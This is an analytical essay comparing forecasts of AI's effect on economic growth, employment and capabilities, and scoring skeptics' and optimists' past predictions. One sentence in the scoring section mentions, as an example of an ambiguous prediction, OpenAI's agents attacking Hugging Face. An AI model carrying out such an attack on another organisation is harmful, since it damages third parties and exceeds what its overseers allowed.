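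All three inputs predate today's AI agents. The 20% comes from a 2023 study that judged which tasks language models could speed up, and the 27% comes from early experiments with writing and customer support. The 23% looks weakest because it comes from a study of computer vision, where the cost of building a separate system for each task often outweighed the savings, while a general-purpose model spreads its development cost over thousands of tasks.

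The table changes the inputs one at a time, and then all together.

| Tasks AI can affect | Share worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.66% |
| 40% | 23% | 14% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 23% | 30% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 50% | 30% | 6% |

Doubling any input doubles the result, so the most important input is the one whose estimate could be furthest off. The share of tasks worth automating could more than quadruple if AI became cheap and reliable enough. But no plausible one-time saving produces explosive growth under this method. If firms automated every task in the economy and each became 30% cheaper, productivity would rise by about 43%, or 3.6% a year for a decade. Faster growth would require tasks to keep getting cheaper.

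Other economists have used the same approach with different inputs. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) adds a timeline for adoption based on earlier technologies. According to Cunningham, it keeps the 23% but assumes that AI can affect about 40% of GDP and that labor savings will grow from 25% to 40%. It forecasts a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's median estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's.

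The 5% in Acemoglu's October 2026 forecast is a share of tasks, so it doesn't mean that 5% of jobs will disappear. It is almost the same as the 4.6% in his 2024 paper, but he now forecasts a 1.5% effect on GDP. That isn't directly comparable with the 0.66% productivity gain in the 2024 paper, because GDP also rises when firms respond to higher productivity by investing more. Aghion and Bunel multiply productivity gains by about 1.5 to allow for this. With that multiplier, Acemoglu's new forecast implies a saving of about 20% per task, compared with 14% in 2024.

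His calculation also leaves out some ways AI could raise output. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the 2024 paper, notes that Acemoglu distinguishes four channels. His headline number includes gains from automation and from help with existing tasks, but not from new products or faster science. That omission is defensible in a ten-year forecast but serious in a thirty-year one.

### Weak links

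Acemoglu's method works best for small changes. If AI takes over much of the economy, the tasks it can't do, or weak links, matter more. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarizes an article by Charles Jones, illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, and better engines wouldn't have saved it.

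Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines did some tasks for free and in unlimited amounts. Output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where s is those tasks' share of the economy's costs and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to 1/(1 − s).

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
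|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly all software) | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 33% (half of all labor) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 |

Skeptics and optimists can both use this formula. In the last column, making 5% of the economy free raises output by only about 5%, but raising the free share from 90% to 95% doubles output, from 10 times today's level to 20 times. If someone expects AI to do nearly everything, their growth forecast therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks.

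The elasticity matters just as much. Conversable Economist reports Jones's estimate that automating half of the economy's inputs would raise GDP by 19%, which matches an elasticity of 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, GDP would double. The effect on annual growth also depends on how long the change takes. Over 20 years, a 19% gain adds about 0.9% a year and a doubling adds about 3.5%.

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their March draft. They cite studies that put the elasticity between capital and labor at roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower. They also point to computers, which became much more powerful while their share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their money on them. This is good evidence about past computers, which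 could do only certain tasks. A more general AI could have a much larger effect by raising s, even if σ stayed the same.

The table also holds the output of the remaining tasks constant, as if people whose work was automated stopped working. If all the freed workers and equipment could move to the remaining tasks, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ). Automating a third of the economy at an elasticity of 0.3 would then raise output by 78% instead of 19%. An accountant can't become an electrician overnight, so the gain would probably start near the lower figure and grow as people retrained. Jones and Tonetti's full model lets labor move between tasks.

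### What separates ordinary growth from an explosion

In the full model, automation produces new ideas, and new ideas make more automation possible. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of assumptions. In one, AI continues the trend in American private business since 1950, where they estimate that machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, machines everywhere improve as they did in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points a year.

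| | AI continues past automation | Every industry improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income if machines can eventually do every task | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060 |

Infinite income is impossible, so the last cell means that the model has stopped being a useful description. The results are preliminary. By May, in slides for the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) had raised the fastest scenario to 13% growth. The blog Bayesian Investor dates that rate to 2040.

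Long-run growth depends on whether some essential tasks will always need people. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the model's assumed rate of human improvement at those tasks. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. But if AI continues the pattern of earlier automation, the two growth paths look the same for about 75 years, so economic data from the next few decades could fit either one.

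There is also a middle case, in which people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. Growth then explodes only if the feedback is strong enough. Jones and Tonetti measure its strength as roughly

Φ = (p + x / (1 − σ)) / g,

where p is how fast people improve (0.5% a year), x is the share of remaining human tasks automated each year, and g is economic growth at the start (3%). Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. The computer industry's numbers give about 2, and those for private business give just under 1.

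With an elasticity of 0.3, the threshold is an automation rate of 1.75% a year, barely above the 1.7% that Jones and Tonetti estimate for private business. Their estimate is too imprecise to show which side of the threshold the economy is on. They made it by having ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list each industry's tasks and judge how far firms had automated them in each decade, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true automation rate were half as high, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

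Their prediction of slow growth over the next few decades is less fragile than their results for the distant future. Just above the threshold, growth would accelerate so slowly that it would look ordinary for a long time. Fast growth by 2040 would require AI to break with the history of most industries.

### Machines that make more machines

Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who predicted 32% growth, argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade. Jones and Tonetti name several jobs that seem likely to need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused patient at night. McCluskey expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of those jobs that growth depends on. He predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

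His argument is that the remaining weak links would no longer be human. People take decades to raise and train, while robots could build more robots, power stations and chip factories. If machines did all the work, growth would be

investment rate × output per dollar of capital − depreciation + rate at which machines improve.

Jones and Tonetti put today's investment rate at 20% of output, annual output at $0.40 per dollar of capital, and depreciation at 5% a year. Full automation with no further improvement in machines would therefore give growth of only 3% a year. If machines also improved by 10% a year, roughly the computer industry's pace, growth would start at 13% and reach 30% after about 12 years. Doubling investment to 40% of output would raise the starting rate to 21%.

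Based on these rough numbers, McCluskey's growth forecast seems reasonable if his date for robots is right. Full automation in 2030 would lead to 30% growth in about 2042, or sooner with more investment. The date for robots is much harder to accept. He says software is no longer the main obstacle and the remaining work is mostly ordinary engineering, and he cites two research systems that showed improved dexterity. But driverless cars finished a long desert race in 2005, and more than twenty years later they still do only a tiny share of all driving. Full automation would require machines to take over many other jobs as well.

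Optimists also expect AI to produce ideas. A cheaper way to do today's work raises output once, but faster research can raise it every year. Aghion, Jones and Jones found that automating research could in theory lead to explosive growth, but research has weak links too. Jones's example, in the abstract of his 2026 paper, is that computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. That example is weaker now that AI models have supplied central ideas in mathematics as well as calculations. A better reason for doubt is that some experiments need scarce compute or years of clinical trials.

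Land and natural resources could also limit growth. Robots can't make more land, and they would need time to build mines and power plants. McCluskey accepts that energy could become a limit after 2030. That weakens his claim that the elasticity stops mattering once human labor isn't the bottleneck, because an energy shortage would limit output just as a labor shortage would.

*The limits to explosive growth*, Samuel Hammond's essay for the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls two well-known reports on explosive growth useful thought experiments with limited methods. It also mentions the historian Ian Morris's point that even ordinary growth would transform the world. At 3.5% a year, the world economy would be about 31 times as large after a century.

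### The range of forecasts

Cunningham's collection contains 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds less than three percentage points a year to growth. Those twelve come from academics, banks such as Goldman Sachs, and international organizations. The two exceptions are Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025) and a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

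| Forecast | Effect on yearly growth | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | adds 0.07 points | AI takes over 4.6% of tasks |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | adds 0.15 points | Adoption follows earlier technologies |
| Aghion and Bunel | adds 0.68 to 1.3 points | Larger savings, or gains like those from electricity |
| Goldman Sachs | adds 1.5 points | AI could do up to a quarter of current work |
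| Korinek and Suh | growth reaches 18% | Full automation within 20 years |
| GATE | growth reaches 30% by 2035 | Enormous investment in compute |

These numbers measure different things. Acemoglu forecasts total factor productivity, while Goldman Sachs forecasts output per worker during the ten years after adoption becomes widespread, whenever that is. The results from Korinek and Suh and from GATE show what would happen under certain assumptions, which the researchers may not think likely. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said he doesn't expect 30% growth in the next ten years. GATE also calculates that the world should have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, around a fifth of world output.

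Surveys are a better guide to what people expect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 working paper, compares the forecasts of academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, somewhat above the official forecasts of 1.7% to 2.0%. So Dario Amodei's talk of 10 to 15% growth is unusual even among people who work at AI companies.

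The economists in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave a 14% chance to a scenario of very rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), they thought this scenario would lead by 2050 to growth of 3.5% a year, a fall to 55% in the share of adults working or looking for work, and 80% of wealth in the hands of the richest tenth.

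The economists forecast 3.5% growth even though they were told to assume the progress in AI that optimists predict, so most of the disagreement is about economics. Their forecast also seems low. If machines could do half of the economy's work for free by 2050, an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 would add about 3 points a year to growth from 2026, for a total of around 5%. An elasticity of 0.3 would add a little over 1 point, which roughly matches the economists' forecast. Their forecast is therefore reasonable if tasks are hard to substitute for one another and many still need people, but it is hard to reconcile with AI that can do nearly everything.

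### What productivity and jobs data show

The US economy grew by 2.4% in 2025, which is close to normal. In October 2026, Business Today quoted Acemoglu as saying "AI isn't in the productivity statistics yet", which fits the small effect in the Federal Reserve staff paper.

National statistics can rule out explosive growth much sooner than they can confirm a small gain. Suppose annual productivity growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. An extra 1.5 points a year would stand out after about four years, an extra 0.7 points after about 18, and Acemoglu's 0.07 points after some 1,800. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore strong evidence that explosive growth hasn't begun, but it can't distinguish Acemoglu's forecast from one several times larger.

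GDP will also miss some of AI's benefits. Conversable Economist suggests that better treatments for cancer or Alzheimer's disease could matter more to people than faster growth. Penn Wharton's forecast excludes new products and quality improvements. So low growth would be weak evidence that AI had changed little, especially in medicine.

The jobs data are more contested. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They don't claim that AI is causing mass unemployment; the title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement". An effect on beginners is plausible because employers often give them the routine, well-specified work that models do best.

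Many economists have blamed high interest rates for rising unemployment among graduates, Chivers reported in Semafor's newsletter. They also suspect that some companies cite AI to disguise layoffs caused by bad management. The timing doesn't show whether interest rates or AI is responsible, because the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, only eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The first version of Brynjolfsson's study, in 2025, found a 13% gap after allowing for shocks that affected whole firms. That weakens the interest-rate explanation, but a firm short of money may still cut junior programmers before other staff.

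Jones's weak-link argument helps test the two explanations. A worker can become more valuable when AI automates only part of a job, as happened with radiologists, but demand for the worker falls when AI automates nearly all of it. If AI is causing the gap, the gap should be widest in junior jobs made up almost entirely of tasks AI can do, and it should persist when interest rates fall. If tight money is the cause, hiring should recover as borrowing gets cheaper, even in the jobs most exposed to AI.

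## How skeptics and optimists have scored so far

Most forecasts of AI-driven growth will take years to test, but many narrower predictions about AI can already be checked. AI test scores rose much faster than most skeptics expected. On GDP and employment, skeptics have so far been more accurate than anyone who expected a quick transformation, though few optimists expected one by 2026.

### How to score a probability

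The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecaster's probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²,

where p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question is therefore (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, and the experts' is 0.84.

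The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability of the actual outcome).

Lower scores are again better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters score 3.8 and the experts 2.5, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.7. The logarithmic score separates the two groups more clearly than the Brier score because it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 1.00), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who gave the event a 0% chance would get an infinite logarithmic score.

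Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by exaggerating to 100%. But a single result is weak evidence of skill, since events with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happen.

Neither rule works on a claim that lacks a date or a clear event. Sam Altman has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon", but without a deadline, this prediction can't be proved wrong. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* shows how to make such a claim testable. For that report, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in which year at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would first report valuations of $10 billion each. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by the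 end of 2032.

Skeptics make vague claims too. The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of that year "nothing particularly scary happens" and AI is "still not meaningfully self-improving". These predictions have a deadline, but people could argue about whether OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face was particularly scary, or whether a doubled pace of progress at Anthropic counts as meaningful self-improvement.

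Conditional forecasts can also be hard to score. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said its dates now assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. If a milestone arrives late after a year in which OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, nobody can be sure whether the forecast was wrong.

### The record so far

Many of the outcomes below come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which also regularly surveys a panel of 339 experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Others come from an October scorecard, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd isn't neutral, because he has published forecasts of fast AI progress, including a March 2025 article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He does grade his own forecasts alongside everyone else's.

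Where a forecast is a number instead of a probability, the table gives the group's median. "Too slow" means AI did better, or earned more, than the forecast.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Made in | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters | 2022 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
| 8.6% chance of the same | Experts | 2022 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
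| 65.7% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | 15 Metaculus users | From December 2024 | 40.7% | Too fast |
| 40% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | 421 people in an AI Digest survey | Around the end of 2024 | 40.7% | About right |
| 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | Panel of experts | 2025 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Panel of experts | Late 2025 | At least 33% | Too slow |
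| 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | Panel of experts | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8 | Very likely too slow |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem around 2054 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | Apparently 2026 | Too slow |
| $16 billion revenue for three AI companies by end of 2025 | The same 421 people | Around the end of 2024 | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| $38 billion revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
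| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| AI writes 90% of code within six months | Dario Amodei | March 2025 | Missed | Too fast |
| No large effect on GDP or employment yet | Most forecasters | 2025 | None visible | About right |

All the revenue figures are annualized.

### Test scores

As with the Olympiad, the superforecasters badly underestimated how well AI would do on the tournament's questions about tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). They gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that AI achieved, while the experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

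The two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 tournament questions that had come due, which also covered subjects like nuclear weapons and climate technology, so the superforecasters weren't worse forecasters in general. Both groups greatly overestimated how fast clean hydrogen and carbon capture would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

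Forecasts of FrontierMath scores have been both too high and too low. The median forecast in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 25 percentage points too high, though only 15 people had answered. By September 2026, scores had already passed the panel's forecast for 2030, and only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. A 2026 audit corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so scores from before and after it may not be strictly comparable.

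Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. He blames his miss partly on treating every percentage point as an equal step, when it is usually the odds of success that grow steadily. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% when the AI Digest survey opened to 40.7% at the end of 2025, so the odds grew by a factor of about 34. Another year of the same growth would give 96%, close to the actual 94%. But OpenAI's o3 reached 24% soon after the survey opened, and the same method gives only 60% if it starts from that score. The calculation is a good reason to think in odds, but it doesn't show that forecasters should have predicted 94%.

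The experts had expected a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has already scored 33%, but it did so by solving 5 problems out of 15, so luck may have helped. A model with a true success rate of 14% would do that well about one time in 20, and several models had tried. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that four earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. But Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, so luck can't explain much of the experts' error.

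The longest time horizon measured by METR nearly reached superforecasters' median year-end forecast before their survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on April 20, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes. The record then had more than seven months to rise the remaining 13% needed to match the median forecast.

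People who follow AI closely made the same kind of mistake. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best model's 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. On March 5, Cotra raised her forecast to over 100 hours, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

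Besides the 12-hour estimate, which was very uncertain, she relied on the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved, in at least some attempts, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. The new forecast may never be scored clearly, because she doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure such a horizon.

When Cotra scored her forecasts for 2025, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

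### The mathematics surprise

The 2054 date is the largest error in the table. Todd reports it from a December 2024 survey of AI researchers who had published at top conferences. It was their median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, each with a $1 million prize. The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem are both on that list. If OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, the median forecast was 28 years too late. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been checked more thoroughly, but a mathematician worked on it with Claude, so it would count only if the question allowed for human help.

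A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), asked a more precise question. In August and September 2025, experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by the end of 2027. They gave 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. The institute will count a solution only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports it. If people and AI worked together, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without it.

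Several forecasters gave low probabilities for procedural reasons. The question requires only a report of a solution, not an award, but they argued that the early dates were almost impossible whatever AI could do, because the Clay institute must wait at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. Others doubted the technology itself, and one expert quoted the Clay institute's president as saying in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

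Optimists did no better on this question as a group. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, lower than the median expert's forecast. If the answer is yes, his logarithmic score will be 2.7, compared with 2.3 for a forecast of 10%. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

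### Revenue

Even people who expected fast progress underestimated AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes the AI Digest survey, whose 421 participants were unusually optimistic about the pace of AI progress. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together earned almost twice what participants had predicted.

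Part of the error came from an outdated figure in the survey, which listed the companies' revenue as $4.7 billion when it was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion.

The next round of forecasts was also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the frontier companies may be too high.

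### The optimists' own predictions

Kokotajlo's reputation comes largely from "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario he published in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly everything right, but that post was written by a colleague who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Two of the misses it lists were events that came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. The scenario can't get a Brier score because it gives no probabilities, but it doesn't look like simple hype, since Kokotajlo expected AI to take longer to master Diplomacy and worried too much about propaganda.

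*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it makes many numerical predictions. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, and some of the results are its own estimates, such as how much AI speeds up research. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event predicted for January 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025, would take about 32 months (21 / 0.65) and arrive in December 2027.

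The measures behind the 65% figure vary widely. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they rose by only 2.5 points. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario at about $20 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown in a graph that the forecasters had published with an error, but at 104% of the pace their model actually predicted.

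The total also depends on the averaging method. The group averaged within categories such as revenue and compute, then across them. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75%, largely because seven of them were about compute, where growth was mostly on schedule.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The increase doesn't clearly show that reality was catching up with the scenario, because the second grading left out some old predictions, including the missed benchmark scores of mid-2025. But revenue had pulled further ahead in the meantime, as one of the scenario's co-authors told a critic at Second Thoughts, and the valuation was nearly back on schedule.

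*AI 2027* was least accurate about how people would react. Its biggest error, at least as measured by one survey, was expecting the public to pay much more attention to AI. Participants in the AI Digest survey also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but its authors found no sign of this.

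Whether 70–90% is a good score depends partly on what the scenario was meant to be. Todd describes it as the story the group thought most likely, which would be earlier than their median dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He had expected AI to surpass human programmers only in 2030, later than in the group's model, and by August he thought the later date looked better.

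Either way, the grades cover the part of the scenario that was easier to predict, which meant extending trends in revenue and benchmarks for 16 months. They don't test its most important claim, that automated research leads to superintelligence within 2027.

Company leaders have generally predicted progress too early, though usually not by much. Todd's rule is that whatever they said would happen in six months has taken six to 18. Amodei's prediction about code roughly fits, since many software teams seem to have reached the level he predicted about a year late. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, within "a year or year and a half". OpenAI announced a solution to it in September 2026. If the proof is correct, the problem was solved by a different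 company than Hassabis expected, about two months later than he predicted.

The leaders' larger claims have not yet been settled. Murphy and colleagues put the leaders' dates for human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave this about a 6% chance. Redwood credited Anthropic for making a prediction, but complained that it was imprecise and lacked intermediate predictions that people could check.

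### The economy

Skeptics who expected the economy to carry on as usual have been right so far. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. The lower employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI may be an early effect, but it is too small to show in national totals.

Skeptics gain little from this, though, because many optimists expected the same. In his 2025 article, Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably continue as normal "for a while". Suppose skeptics had given a 99% chance of no large effect by the end of 2026, and optimists 95%. The result would favor the skeptics by a ratio of only 99 to 95, or 1.04. By comparison, the experts' probability on the Olympiad question was 3.7 times the superforecasters'.

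Skeptics have been more accurate about output and jobs, but both camps underestimated how much customers would use AI and spend on it. Most forecasters expected 4% of work tasks to involve AI at the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. Revenue also grew much faster than expected.

Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as skeptics predict. This described 2025 well, except for revenue. The gap may mean that the economy responds with a delay, as the history of electric motors suggests. In that case the skeptics' good record on output would be temporary, and the scores so far can't rule that out.

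### How much these results can prove

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes forecasters seem to have underestimated progress more than they did. A benchmark record can only go up, so a forecast of 75% by 2030 can be proven too low in 2026 but can't be proven too high until the end of 2030. A list of forecasts that have already failed will therefore contain too many that underestimated progress. Todd's scorecard and the panel's 2026 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro both have this problem.

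The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because all its deadlines had passed. Of its five benchmark medians, two were almost exactly right, two were too low by more than 10 points, and one was 7 points too high. This record is much better than Todd's title suggests, although most participants already expected fast progress.

The results also provide far fewer independent tests than they appear to. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the superforecasters did on all four AI benchmarks, by factors of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. But general improvements in language models raised all four scores together. If the benchmarks amount to one test, the evidence favors the experts' view of AI by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the factors, which would give about 65 to 1, is valid only if the four results are independent.

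Accurate benchmark forecasts may not be strong evidence about longer timelines either. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI explains that two people, such as Lifland and Ege Erdil, can agree about future test scores and still disagree about what those scores mean for the world. More test scores can't settle that kind of disagreement.

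The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar in its tournament, where accuracy on short-run questions had almost no relation to people's views on long-run risks. Only 38 of the 172 questions had come due, and the next large group comes due in 2030. One question in that group is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

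The expert panel's forecasts will be scored in December 2030, when its members vote on whether AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. In 2025 they gave an average probability of 28% to the slow scenario, in which AI stays close to its 2025 abilities, and 23% to the rapid one. After AI's results in mathematics in 2026, the 28% already looks too high. But the rapid scenario also includes robots that can enter any home in the world, wash the dishes and fix the plumbing faster than most people, so strong results in mathematics won't be enough to prove the optimists right.

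## How a summary of forecasts becomes one-sided

A summary of forecasts is one-sided when its conclusion depends on the sources, definitions and dates its author chose, and another reasonable choice would have led to a different conclusion. A writer who lists only forecasts of test scores can make skeptics look foolish, and one who lists only forecasts of GDP can do the same to anyone who expected a quick transformation, even if every figure is correct. The author may be honest, since often someone repeats an accurate number without its date, condition or definition.

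### A January forecast in the October news

On October 12, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The article dates the change to January but presents it as his current view. By October, Kokotajlo's group had published two more updates, both of which moved its forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) did so in April because coding agents had improved faster than expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts somewhat earlier again in August. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger change, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic.

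The table gives medians for Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is AI good enough that the company would choose AI alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. In the project, "AGI" means AI that can match or beat leading human experts at nearly every kind of mental work.

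| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

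Kokotajlo never gave 2034 as his median for AGI. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* and TechCentral.ie both gave that year for superintelligence when they covered the January revision. Voss gives it first for AGI and shortly afterward for superintelligence. The superintelligence date may not have been Kokotajlo's either. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the project complained that the Guardian and other newspapers had mistaken the default forecast on its website, which used Lifland's assumptions, for Kokotajlo's view. The project wrote to each publication it had criticized, and the only one that replied denied any error.

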